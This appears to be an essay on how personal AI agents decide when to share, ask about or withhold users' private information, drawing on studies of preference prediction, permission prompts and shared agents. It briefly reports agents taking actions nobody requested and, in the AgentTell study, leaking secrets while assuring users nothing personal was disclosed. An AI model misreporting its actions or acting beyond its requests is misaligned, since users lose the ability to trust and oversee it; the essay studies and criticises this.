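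Researchers were building assistants to predict individual privacy decisions long before language models could. As Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, early assistants sorted phone users into a few privacy profiles and set each person's app permissions to match. Later ones also based their predictions on which app made the request and what it requested. These systems needed many users to upload their decisions to one place, and they adapted poorly to new settings.

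A language model can handle kinds of data that don't appear in any of the decisions it was given. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used this ability to predict what data people would let an agent share. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant went through 20 tasks, such as booking a flight, and chose whether the assistant should always share each piece of data, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

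The prediction model combined a language model, which was given the participant's earlier decisions, with a method for finding other participants who had made similar decisions.

| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Personal details and stated attitudes, but no earlier decisions | 66.9% |
| Also decisions from 1 to 4 earlier tasks | 77.7% |
| Also decisions from 4 to 16 earlier tasks | 85.1% |
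| The same, answering only when confident | 94.4% |

Participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so an agent that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time. Without access to a person's earlier decisions, the model did slightly worse than that. Age, education and opinions about privacy alone barely helped, but a handful of the person's earlier decisions helped considerably.

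The 94.4% figure applies to only 25.9% of the requests. Out of 100 requests, an agent in this mode would decide about 26, get one or two of them wrong, and ask its user about the other 74. That is a sensible way to start, but it would not save the user much work.

The test also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers, because only those express a lasting preference. When the task needed the data, participants gave one of those answers only about 45% of the time. The rest of the time, they wanted the assistant to ask again, perhaps because their answer would depend on the details.

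Participants split almost evenly over some of the most sensitive data, such as account credentials and employment details, but largely agreed about hobbies and music. General norms are therefore least useful to an agent in some of the cases where a mistake could do serious harm.

Even a model that perfectly predicted people's decisions would repeat their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that learns from such decisions will share the data too, although participants might have refused if they had known the task didn't need it.

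### Reasoning from precedent

Wu and colleagues' model gives an answer but no reason that a user could easily check. Flemings and colleagues' method, ARIEL, answers only when it can point to an earlier decision. It describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity. In their example, a user has allowed her agent to give a bank her full Social Security number to open an account. The bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose.

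1. Before any request arrives, a language model arranges the possible values of each parameter on a ladder. It uses the user's past decisions and falls back on general norms where there are none. On the ladder for types of data, more sensitive types stand higher, so the partial number is below the full one.
2. When the bank's request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier decisions that differ from it in at most one parameter. The earlier approval qualifies, because only the type of data has changed.
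3. The language model places the two types of data on the ladder.
4. A fixed rule compares them. The user approved something more sensitive in the same circumstances, so her approval also covers the partial number.
5. If several earlier decisions apply, the majority wins. If there is a tie, or if none applies, the agent asks the user.

Approval of one request entails approval of any other in which the data is no more sensitive, the recipient is at least as trusted, the sender has at least as much authority, and the purpose and safeguards are at least as strong. Refusal of a request entails refusal of any other in which the data is at least as sensitive, the recipient is no more trusted, the sender has no more authority, and the purpose and safeguards are no stronger.

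| Earlier decision about the bank | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | The bank wants part of it | Approve |
| Refused part of the number | The bank wants all of it | Refuse |
| Approved part of the number | The bank wants all of it | Ask the user |
| Refused the full number | The bank wants part of it | Ask the user |
| Approved the full number | A tax official wants all of it for a tax return | Ask the user |

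In the last row, both the recipient and the purpose have changed, so the earlier decision doesn't count.

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two older surveys. One asked what a smart home assistant may share, and the other asked about students' data, such as whether a professor may send grades to parents. The researchers gave ARIEL 60 of each participant's answers as history and had it predict ten others. They used 500 participants from the first survey and 302 from the second.

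They measured success mainly with the F1 score for approvals, which is high only if most of the agent's approvals are correct and it finds most of the requests the user would approve. On the smart home survey, GPT-5 scored 27.1 with general norms alone, and showing it the participant's 60 earlier answers raised the score to 79.0. The score rose less on the education survey, from 62.9 to 74.0, but this is still good evidence that personal history helps a lot. By comparison, a written privacy statement helped GPT-4o only slightly in Groschupp and colleagues' study.

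ARIEL improved the scores further. Its headline result, a 40.6% cut in error, comes from GPT-5 on the education survey, where the F1 score rose from 74.4 to 84.8. Error here means the distance to a perfect score, which fell from 25.6 to 15.2. But ARIEL answered only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while the comparison method answered 2,961.

Most of ARIEL's improvement came from leaving the hard requests to the user, so a fairer comparison uses only the 1,603 requests it answered. On those, GPT-5 scored 82.0 just by reading the participant's history, so the logic added 2.8 points rather than 10.4. Across the three large models and both surveys, the gain on answered requests ranged from 0.1 to 5.4 points.

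Knowing which requests to leave to the user is valuable in itself. When the researchers allowed GPT-5 to say that it couldn't tell, it did so for only 59 of the 3,020 requests, although its answers were much worse on the ones that ARIEL would have passed to the user. The user can also see which earlier decision ARIEL relied on. If it sends the bank her partial number, for example, she can tell it that the earlier case was different.

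In practice, the method needs a user who has already made dozens of decisions. With 20 earlier decisions instead of 60, ARIEL's answers were only slightly worse, but it could answer far fewer requests. A new user has no earlier decisions, so she would have to answer every request herself.

### When less detail is worse

ARIEL's rule assumes that a person who accepts sharing something more sensitive will also accept sharing something less sensitive. Its main example treats less detail as less sensitive, which seems safe for a Social Security number but can fail when the recipient fills in the missing detail.

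Suppose a man breaks his wrist and lets his agent tell his employer. A week later the employer asks why he will miss another day, and the agent considers replying that he has "a medical issue". This is vaguer, so a model would probably rank it as less sensitive than "a broken wrist", and ARIEL would approve it. But the employer may now wonder about cancer, addiction or a breakdown, which "a broken wrist" had ruled out.

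The man accepted that his employer would know about the broken wrist, not that his employer would know only of a medical issue and might guess something worse. The assumption looks logical because anyone who hears about the wrist can deduce that there is a medical issue.

The rule can also make ARIEL too restrictive. If he had refused to let the agent say "a medical issue" because it sounds alarming, ARIEL would infer that he also refuses the more detailed "a broken wrist", which he would have been happy to share.

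Coarse ladders make this worse. Flemings and colleagues print one that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced for a real participant, and its top rung is "highly sensitive health and medical data". If a model put both a broken wrist and a diagnosis of depression on that rung, it would be judging sensitivity by category, with all the problems that brings, and would treat the two as equally sensitive. Approval to tell an employer about the wrist would then count as approval to mention the depression, unless other decisions outweighed it.

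Flemings and colleagues accept that the order of the rungs can depend on the recipient. For example, someone might mind a parent knowing their income more than their Social Security number, but feel the opposite about a friend. Separate ladders for each recipient would help, but each user would have to make more decisions. Half of the 20 errors the researchers examined already came from faulty ladders, typically because a recipient such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the person's history.

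Another five errors came from people whose answers were contradictory by ARIEL's logic. One participant refused to share bank details for making transactions but agreed when the request gave no purpose. This may have been a slip, or the mention of transactions may have made the participant think of money leaving the account. In the second case, the answers were reasonable and the ladder was wrong.

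A better test would compare what the employer is likely to believe after each message with what the man would want him to believe. The agent would then have to predict both the employer's guesses and the man's wishes. Neither survey could show how often this matters, because they covered fixed types of data and didn't compare different ways of describing the same fact.

### Who gets misjudged

The studies of personal history treat survey answers as the truth about what people want, but participants faced no real consequences for their answers, such as losing a job or having a stranger come to their home. ARIEL also learned from and predicted answers in the same survey, so its scores show how consistently people answer one questionnaire, not whether they would stand by those answers later. Even accurate predictions of people's choices don't prove that the choices reflect what they want.

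Neither survey that Flemings and colleagues used was about an AI agent acting for the participant. Guo and colleagues found that people are less tolerant of being named when an assistant sends the message, so an agent that learned from the survey answers might share too freely.

Averages also hide large differences between users. In Wu and colleagues' study, the full model was right 97.6% of the time for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% of the time for the worst-predicted fifth. Each person had about 42 decisions in the test, so even if the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would have produced a gap of roughly 93% to 77%. The actual gap is much wider, so the model predicted some people's decisions less well than others'.

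The people the model misjudged tended to have less history and more varied preferences. One participant shared freely about travel, health and the smart home but often refused to share about social life, finance and shopping. It is not strange to want help with fitness but keep finances private, yet the model was right about this person 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Comparison with other users also helped these people less. Recommendations from similar participants were right 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted group and 89.5% for the worst-predicted. A model may have few similar users to learn from for someone in rare circumstances, such as a woman hiding from a violent former partner, and a wrong guess could be most dangerous for her. An accuracy score gives that error the same weight as needlessly refusing to share someone's favourite film.

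Wu and colleagues suggest setting the required confidence separately for each user. An agent could record how often its user overrules it and ask her more often if it predicts her decisions poorly. But she can overrule only the decisions she sees, and if the agent sends a message without asking, she may never learn what it contained.

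## What a wrong judgment costs under each approach

Suppose Ruth is ten weeks pregnant and has told only her partner. Her personal agent reads her calendar and inbox and answers colleagues who want to meet with her. It could reveal her pregnancy whether it follows a company's default, Ruth's own instructions or its own guess about what she would mind. But these mistakes affect different people, and some are much easier to find and fix than others.

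| | Default | Declaration | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | The rule doesn't suit this user | She left something out, allowed too much or forgot an old rule | The model guesses wrongly about her |
| Who suffers most | People unlike the average user | People who are busy or whose lives have changed | People with little history or unusual preferences |
| Who can notice | Anyone who reads the rule | The user, if she rereads her rules | Often nobody |
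| How to prevent a repeat | The company changes the rule, or the user changes the setting | The user edits her rule | Someone has to discover the wrong guess first |

None of the three approaches can undo a disclosure. If Ruth's manager learns that she is pregnant, she can't make him forget it. An agent that withheld too much can usually share the information later, although that doesn't help someone who needed it sooner.

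### How each approach goes wrong

If the default lets colleagues see appointment titles, it exposes "antenatal clinic" for every user in Ruth's position. But she can look up the rule and call the appointment "errand" instead, and the company can learn of the problem from a single complaint and fix it for everybody.

Even a carefully chosen default fits many people badly. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, showed 300 Americans messages that an agent had drafted, and listed the facts in each that broke general privacy norms. At least 80 participants thought sharing those facts would do no harm. Another 64 named harmful facts that weren't on the list. A default that withheld only the listed facts would therefore have been too strict for about 27% of participants and too lax for about 21%. Some of the facts concerned other people, though, such as a therapist's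 patient, so the user's willingness to share them doesn't settle whether the agent should.

With declarations, the mistake is usually an omission, a broad permission or an old rule. Two years ago, when her calendar contained only meetings, Ruth may have let her whole team see it. Wu and colleagues found that, at least once, 97% of their participants shared data that a task didn't need and 91% withheld data that it did need. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, about half the active users of its coding agent's command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, like Robb's "always allow".

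The user can trace such a mistake to something she did, so she can correct it, but the company can also point to her consent. In Yan's experiment, the agents of people who had written rules carried out 148 actions that nobody had asked for. The users had approved 133 of these when prompted, so a log would make them look responsible for those actions.

A wrong inference may affect only one person, so the company won't get many similar complaints. It is also more likely to rest on a stereotype when the agent knows little about the user. With only a person's stated attitudes and personal details such as age, Wu and colleagues' model allowed 30.6% of the requests that the person would have refused, compared with 15.2% when it had the person's full history. Older participants gave fewer lasting permissions, so a model that had learned this might withhold too much about a 70-year-old who shares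 freely.

Withholding too much can be just as serious an error. Even with the full history, the model refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that participants had allowed. Such an agent would be useless for shopping, but its user would notice. She is less likely to notice if the agent sees that she is 32 and has stopped buying wine, guesses that she is pregnant, and steers her away from a work trip.

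### To protect a secret, the agent has to discover it

Ruth's pregnancy isn't stated anywhere in her files. To infer that Thursday's appointment is sensitive, the agent may first have to deduce the pregnancy from her other data, and it might then store that conclusion in its memory or include it in a summary on a shared screen. A default of never telling colleagues why someone is away would protect her without anyone having to discover the pregnancy, and so would an instruction from Ruth to keep her medical appointments private.

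What an agent knows can also affect what it does. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this with web-browsing agents run by six models. The user told each agent, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." The agent then did a task on one website that required reading a private fact, and a second task on another website. The second site offered options matching possible values of the fact, as well as a general option that would complete the task equally well.

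In one scenario, the agent read that its user belonged to an organization, such as a trade union, and then had to register the user for a community event. It could register through that organization or choose "Continue without an organization". Agents chose the user's organization in 90.3% of sessions, revealing the user's membership to the event's website.

Across all 20 scenarios, agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of sessions, though some of these matches may have been chance. Agents that wrote a reminder not to share the secret still revealed it 56.7% of the time, so the reminder helped little. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent also assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

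Ruth's agent could make the same mistake when it signs her up for a company dinner. If the form offers a "pregnancy-safe menu", choosing it would be thoughtful but would also reveal her pregnancy to the organizer. Because the agent wouldn't have mentioned the pregnancy, it might sincerely report that it had kept the secret.

One remedy is to infer no more than necessary. The agent can treat every appointment at a medical address as private without working out what each one is for. This would also hide a routine eye test that Ruth wouldn't mind mentioning, but that would do little harm. Shahriar and colleagues found that an agent was more likely to leak a secret it had actively used in the earlier task, which is another argument against reasoning about secrets unnecessarily.

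### A refusal can give the secret away

Suppose Ruth's colleague Tom often asks her agent why she is away. It usually tells him that she is at the dentist or collecting her son from school. If this time it replies, "I can't discuss that," Tom has a reason to wonder about this absence.

We can illustrate how much Tom learns from a refusal with invented numbers. Before he asks, Tom thinks there is a 10% chance Ruth is hiding something about her health. If she is, her agent refuses to explain an absence 90% of the time, and if she isn't, it refuses 2% of the time. His odds start at 1 to 9, and the refusal multiplies them by 90/2, or 45. They are now 5 to 1, so he is 83% sure she is hiding something.

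A rule Ruth wrote could cause the same problem if it covered only one kind of appointment. But inference is especially prone to it, because its purpose is to treat similar questions differently when their answers differ in sensitivity.

Database researchers have studied this problem in systems that refuse some queries. UT Austin's *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, warns that denials can reveal sensitive data and describes a solution, simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to refuse without looking at the true answer to the new query, so the refusal can't reveal anything about that answer. Ruth's agent might apply this by never explaining any absence. Tom would then learn nothing from its silence about Thursday, but it would also no longer tell him about the dentist.

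Even that may not be enough if Tom can see other data. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a paper on databases, points out that someone can often work out a hidden item from the items around it. If Tom can see that Ruth is busy every fourth Thursday morning, he may be able to work out why without her agent telling him.

Language models are also bad at acting as if they had no secret. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. None of the stories contained the word. A second model then read two stories and had to pick the one written by a model with a particular secret word. It was right 79% of the time for the model that leaked most, compared with 50% by chance.

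When the researchers told the models to avoid every theme associated with the word, most of them overdid it. One that was hiding "patience" wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at over ninety. The second model then usually picked the wrong story, so anyone who reversed its answers could recover much of the information. The word did become harder to name exactly, with correct guesses falling from 45 in 210 attempts to 2.

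Short jokes didn't reveal the secret, because the models wrote much the same stock jokes whatever it was. A scheduling email is probably closer to a short joke than to a story, so it should leak less than a story would. The result suggests using a stock reply for every absence, such as "Ruth isn't available on Thursday", instead of writing a tactful new one when there is something to hide.

### When to share, ask or withhold

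An agent can also ask its user before it replies. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early program that read a user's emails, estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked her or opened her calendar. Horvitz's principle was to choose the action with the highest expected value, and this works for disclosures too.

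Let p be the chance that Ruth would object to a disclosure. Suppose sharing is worth 1 if she welcomes it and −20 if she objects, withholding is worth 0, and asking her first subtracts 0.2 from the result. These values are invented, and for now we also assume that she reads every question and answers it correctly.

- Sharing is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 20, which is 1 − 21p.
- Asking is worth (1 − p) × 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8 − p. The agent shares only if she agrees, but it pays for the question either way.
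- Withholding is always worth 0.

Sharing is better than asking when 1 − 21p > 0.8 − p, which simplifies to p < 0.01. Asking is better than withholding when 0.8 − p > 0, or p < 0.8. The agent should therefore share without asking if p is below 1%, ask if p is between 1% and 80%, and withhold if p is above 80%.

| Chance that she objects | Value of sharing | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
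| 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.80 | Share |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.79 | Share or ask |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.70 | Ask |
| 50% | −9.50 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 80% | −15.80 | 0.00 | Ask or withhold |
| 90% | −17.90 | −0.10 | Withhold |

If the agent can't ask, perhaps because Ruth is asleep, it should share when 1 − 21p is above 0, which means when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Asking is most useful at this cut-off, where sharing and withholding are both worth 0. Asking there is worth 1 − 1/21, or about 0.95, before subtracting the burden of the question. If that burden is more than about 0.95, asking is never the best choice.

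The 1% boundary is the burden of asking divided by the harm of an unwelcome disclosure. If the harm to Ruth of revealing the pregnancy were 1,000 instead of 20, the agent should share without asking only if p is below 0.02%. The 80% boundary stays the same however harmful the disclosure is, because we assume that asking always prevents an unwelcome disclosure.

These cut-offs are hard for current predictors to meet. Wu and colleagues' model was 85% accurate overall, and 7.2% of its approvals were wrong. If a correct approval is worth 1 and an unwelcome disclosure −20, the model's average approval would be worth 0.928 − 0.072 × 20, or about −0.51. An agent that acted on all of these approvals would then do worse than one that shared nothing. But many of the requests were for data such as music preferences, where a mistake would do far less harm.

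The agent can often take a fourth option and share less. Horvitz recommended that an uncertain program do "less" but do it correctly. For example, the agent can tell Tom when Ruth is free without telling him anything else about her day.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the agent makes 50 disclosures without asking, each with a 1% chance that Ruth would object. If the risks are independent, the chance that she would object to at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. The chance would be lower if the mistakes tended to involve the same few facts, as some of the leaks in CIMemories apparently did.

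The 1% cut-off is still correct if we only add up benefits and harms. On average, 49.5 of the 50 disclosures are welcome and 0.5 are unwelcome, for a total of 49.5 − 10, or 39.5. Asking about all 50 would give the same total. But Ruth may not think that 49 convenient emails make up for one that reveals the pregnancy to her manager. If she wants at most a 5% chance of any unwelcome disclosure in the 50, the risk of each has to be about 0.1%, a tenth of the cut-off.

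### Whether asking works

Under the rule, the agent asks over a very wide range, but only because we assumed that users answer correctly. Users who stop paying attention are a bigger problem than the time each question takes. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action spent only about eight seconds on each.

Anthropic's paid testers grew less careful as the session went on and refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

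Even an attentive user may lack the information she needs to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this information may lie outside the action itself. If the agent asks Ruth whether it can show Tom her Thursday calendar, she also needs to know what he has already seen.

People also miss private facts in messages they read. Zhang and colleagues asked each participant to imagine a situation, such as posting a personal update for coworkers or answering their mother's question about work. Participants wrote their own message and then read an agent's version, which contained facts that general norms would keep private. The researchers asked which message they preferred before mentioning privacy, then pointed out those facts and asked how harmful it would be to share each one.

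In their own messages, participants revealed on average 15.7% of the facts they later called harmful. But 48% either preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. If both groups had sent the agent's version, the share would have risen to 55.0%. If only those who strictly preferred it had sent it, the share would have been 38.4%. The lower figure, still more than twice the original rate, is the safer estimate because someone who likes both messages might send either.

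Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. This figure slightly understates how well people did, because some saw no harm in the message even after the researchers had explained it, and so had no privacy reason to reject it. Of the about 216 participants who did see some harm afterwards, 85 (39%) had rejected the message for privacy reasons. Another 38 had rejected it for other reasons, often because it didn't sound like them. They might have sent it if the agent had imitated their style better.

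Participants played a role with invented data, and people may be more careful with their own secrets. The researchers had also picked messages that contained every fact on their list. But participants had just written a message themselves, which probably made them think harder than someone who glances at a draft and presses "send". The models were also old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may leak less, but they also write better, and many participants chose the agent's message because it was detailed and useful.

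Confidence doesn't seem to protect people either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident when they missed its hidden errors. An unwanted detail in a polite email is similarly easy to miss, because the email still serves its purpose.

To include this in the decision rule, let c be the share of unwelcome disclosures that the user catches when the agent asks. Asking is then worth (1 − p) − 20p(1 − c) − 0.2, assuming she never refuses a disclosure she would have welcomed.

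| Share that the user catches | Chance of objection at which asking is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% to 80% |
| 60%, as when Yan's participants decided on every action | 1.7% to 8.9% |
| 39%, as in Zhang and colleagues' study | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| Less than 21% | Never |

The 21% limit again comes from the point where sharing and withholding are both worth 0. Asking is then worth 20c/21 − 0.2, which is positive only if c is above 0.21. Anthropic's testers fell below this limit even at the start of their sessions. But they were checking commands, not messages about themselves, and some of Yan's participants may have approved unrequested actions because they liked them. The table therefore shows how much the results depend on attention, but it doesn't estimate how attentive Ruth would be.

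It also changes what the agent should do. When p is 30%, for example, the agent should ask a perfectly attentive user but withhold if the user catches 60% of mistakes. An agent that asks whenever it is in doubt relies on its user to be more careful than most people seem to be.

Asking fewer and better questions should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that permission prompts fell by 84% when its coding agent could act freely inside an isolated space. A personal agent could similarly read and sort files without asking, and ask only when something is about to reach another person. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. People probably read plans more carefully, though they may also reject them because they want the work done differently.

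The question could also name the fact and the recipient. After Zhang and colleagues did this, the share of participants who mentioned privacy concerns about using the agent rose from 15% to 37%. Asking people to rate how harmful something is will make some of them look for harm, but a question like "Tell Tom about Thursday's clinic appointment?" at least draws their attention to what would be shared and with whom.

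### Letting inference tighten but not loosen

Another way to limit mistakes is to let the agent withhold more than a default requires based on its own inference, but share more than the default allows only if the user consents. If colleagues can normally see the titles of Ruth's appointments, her agent can hide Thursday's because it guesses that she would mind. But if the default hides medical appointments, the agent needs her consent to reveal one, even if it guesses that she wouldn't mind.

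The main argument for this rule is that wrongly sharing something does more harm than wrongly withholding it. With the values above, the losses are 20 and 1. An agent that wrongly withholds something can also share it later. Under this rule, a stranger who persuades the agent that Ruth wouldn't mind still can't get the information without her consent. A company that profits from sharing also can't loosen her default by training its model to make optimistic guesses. People may find the rule easier to accept too, since participants in Groschupp and colleagues' study were more willing to side with a model when it was stricter than they had been.

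Some systems already work partly like this. In the default mode of Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check reviews commands even if the user has written a very broad rule allowing them. The rule stays in the user's settings but doesn't apply in that mode. Yan's prototype follows the strictest rule when several apply. A similar check might have caught Robb's "always allow" before Muse gave out his address.

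The agent shouldn't make a specific instruction stricter in the same way. If Ruth tells it to let a caterer know that she is pregnant, she has already considered that recipient and that fact. Overriding her would be presumptuous, and the caterer might serve her food she can't safely eat.

How much the rule protects people depends on the default it starts from. Out of every 100 requests in Wu and colleagues' test, participants wanted to share about 69 and withhold about 31. If the default is to share everything and inference can only add restrictions, an agent with their model's error rates would share 59 of the 69 and 5 of the 31, the same result as letting the model decide everything by itself. If the default is to withhold everything, the agent shares nothing without consent, so Ruth has to give up sharing all 69 or answer questions about them.

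Consent for a whole context would mean fewer questions. For example, Ruth could let the agent discuss her health with any clinic where she has an appointment. But the broader her consent, the more it resembles "always allow", and she might grant it without much thought. The agent could ask when she isn't in the middle of something else, and the permission could expire after a few months.

Over-withholding also affects some users more than others. The man who blogs about his multiple sclerosis would have to keep giving consent to share things he has never hidden, while someone with more typical preferences would hardly notice the rule. If the agent relies on stereotypes, it might be especially protective of older people or people with disabilities who never asked for this. They may not find out, because they aren't notified when the agent leaves something out. The agent could show each user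 a weekly list of what it has withheld, but that list would gather her sensitive information in one place, and she would need to read it somewhere private.

Withholding information can be the more dangerous mistake. A paramedic who asks about Ruth's medication needs to know that she is pregnant, and the agent may not have time to get her consent. The default therefore has to allow some disclosures in an emergency, and the agent shouldn't restrict them based on its own inferences about what is sensitive. Hiding information can also draw attention to it. If the agent hides only Thursday's appointment in an otherwise open calendar, Tom may notice the gap, so it would be better to show every appointment that week as "busy".

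The rule also makes the agent keep secrets for too long. At fourteen weeks, Ruth tells everyone at work in person that she is pregnant, so the agent doesn't hear about it. When Tom asks the agent for the due date so he can organize a present, it replies that Ruth isn't sharing personal information. Ruth could fix this with one sentence to the agent, but first she would have to realize that it is still keeping the secret.

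## Who has the right to decide

When Ruth tells her agent that Tom may now know the due date, the agent should do as she says. Her right to decide probably doesn't depend only on her being the best judge of her own wishes. People write vague privacy rules, approve requests without reading them and overlook private facts in drafts, and Ruth would lose her right as soon as a model could judge her wishes better than she does.

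### Knowing better and having the final word

Suppose a model has learned Ruth's habits over several years. In 90% of cases, it correctly predicts whether she will still be glad about a disclosure a month later. Her own decisions match how she feels a month later in 80% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, Ruth and the model disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the model is right in 18 of those. With these invented numbers, Ruth would usually do better to follow the model when they disagree.

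Ruth is eleven weeks pregnant and decides to tell her manager. Her AI agent predicts that she will regret it, and it is probably right, so it should warn her. But if it leaves the news out of her email without telling her, it wrongs her, even if she would have regretted sending it. Similarly, Ruth's sister has no right to cast Ruth's vote, even if she can predict it perfectly.

The model makes better estimates here, but Ruth has the authority to make the final decision. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people who know better are therefore entitled to give orders.

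Competence still matters a great deal because Ruth has said nothing about most of the facts in her files, and for those her agent should use the best available estimate of how sensitive they are. Her authority matters when she disagrees with an estimate, and it includes the right to tell the agent to stop estimating.

The case for giving Ruth this authority depends on her position rather than her skill:

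1. The information is about her.
2. She bears the consequences of sharing or withholding it.
3. She can revise the decision if it turns out badly.
4. A person in that position should have the final word.
5. So Ruth should have the final word.

A better model doesn't refute this argument, because none of its premises is that Ruth predicts well. But the first three premises are not always true.

### Information about other people

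Suppose Nadia emails her friend Ruth to say that she is leaving her husband. The email is in Ruth's inbox, but it is about Nadia, who would also suffer most if the news got out. The argument for Ruth's authority therefore barely applies to this email.

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed a theory of how people handle such confidences. According to *Conceptualization and Operationalization* (Petronio and Child, 2020), people believe they own their private information. When they share it with someone, that person becomes a co-owner, and the original owner expects the co-owner to follow three kinds of rules.

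| Kind of rule | What it settles | What Nadia might say |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage | Who else may know | "You can tell your partner" |
| Permeability | How much they may know | "But don't say why I'm leaving" |
| Control | How far the co-owner may decide alone | "Ask me before you tell anyone else" |

Nadia's rules don't mention software. She probably wouldn't object to a spam filter scanning her email, but a personal agent can store the news, combine it with other facts and repeat it, and may also pass it to the company behind the agent. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) similarly describes AI partners as both trusted insiders and proxies for the platform.

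Petronio's theory describes what people expect, which doesn't prove they are entitled to it. Petronio and Child note that studies disagree about whether recipients follow the owner's rules. Some recipients never agreed to any rules. The textbook website A First Look calls a person who neither sought nor wanted the information a "reluctant confidant". Some facts belong to two people from the start, such as Ruth's pregnancy, which is also her partner's news.

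A reasonable starting rule is that any co-owner may tell an agent to share less, but none may allow it to share more on the others' behalf. Ruth could tell her agent to ignore Nadia's email, but she couldn't authorize it to tell Tom. The rule needs exceptions. For example, if Ruth's partner carries a genetic disease, her doctor needs to know, whatever her partner prefers.

Software can enforce part of such a rule. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) describes a system that stores each memory with a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The system later gives the memory to the model only if everyone in the new conversation is on that list or someone has explicitly granted an exception. In 10,000 simulated histories, no forbidden memory reached the model, while ordinary search put forbidden memories in 82% of the contexts it assembled.

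This would keep Nadia's news out of a chat with Tom, but it would also keep a caterer from learning about her nut allergy if she had mentioned it only to Ruth. Someone would have to grant an exception, and the software can't determine whether that should be Ruth or Nadia.

### When several people share one system

The benchmark *PiSAs* measures how well models handle such competing claims without this kind of enforcement. Its 265 invented scenarios involve teams that share an AI system for decisions such as assigning work or discharging a hospital patient. The researchers labelled every fact by whether the decision requires it and which users may see it. For example, a colleague who schedules a meeting needs to know that someone is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment.

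The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and instructed all of them to put privacy first. These are the averages across the eight:

| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts used | Restricted facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts found | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 36.8% | 100% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
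| One agent per user, in direct contact | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

The 100% figure is true by definition, because every user can talk to the one agent that holds everything. Separate agents leaked less, largely because they shared less information overall, including information the task needed. Depending on the model and arrangement, between 79.6% and 100% of runs contained at least one leak or missed a needed fact. That standard is strict, but every task could be completed without either failure.

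The leaks were mostly facts that seemed relevant. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran the single agent, it used 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a needed fact and 42.9% of the facts that merely looked useful. So an agent probably won't mention Nadia's separation in a message about Ruth's tax return. It is more likely to mention it when Ruth has to move a dinner because Nadia needs her that evening.

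Adding private and shared memory to separate agents run by GPT-5.6 Sol helped them find 14 to 25 percentage points more of the needed facts. But it also raised the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strict the privacy instructions were.

The researchers based the labels on regulations, workplace policies and people's roles. Experts who checked the IT scenarios mostly agreed with the labels, but the colleagues in the scenarios had no say in who could see facts about them. A system with a perfect score would therefore follow the workplace's norms, but a colleague might still object to who could see those facts.

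### What the household exemption covers

European data protection law gives Nadia few rights against Ruth. Article 2 of the GDPR exempts a person who handles data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". According to Recital 18, this can include private correspondence and keeping addresses, so the exemption probably covers Ruth when she lets an agent sort her personal email.

The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the agent, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. Nadia may therefore have GDPR rights against a company she has never dealt with, but not against the friend who gave it her email.

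Ruth would also lose the exemption if she used the data for work or made it public, according to *What is the household exemption?* by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In the 2003 *Lindqvist* case, the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a web page, including one colleague's foot injury. The court also refused it to František Ryneš, who put a camera on his house after strangers attacked his family, because the camera filmed the public footpath as well (*The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording*, 2014).

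An agent can easily cross these boundaries. It might use the same memory for family dinners and client meetings, or post a birthday message that reveals a friend's age. Users who fall outside the exemption may have legal duties themselves. Van Mil and Quintais (2022) argue in *A Matter of (Joint) control?* that people who use Google Assistant will probably count as joint controllers of other people's data, which means they share legal responsibility with Google for at least collecting it. The researchers think these rules reach too far.

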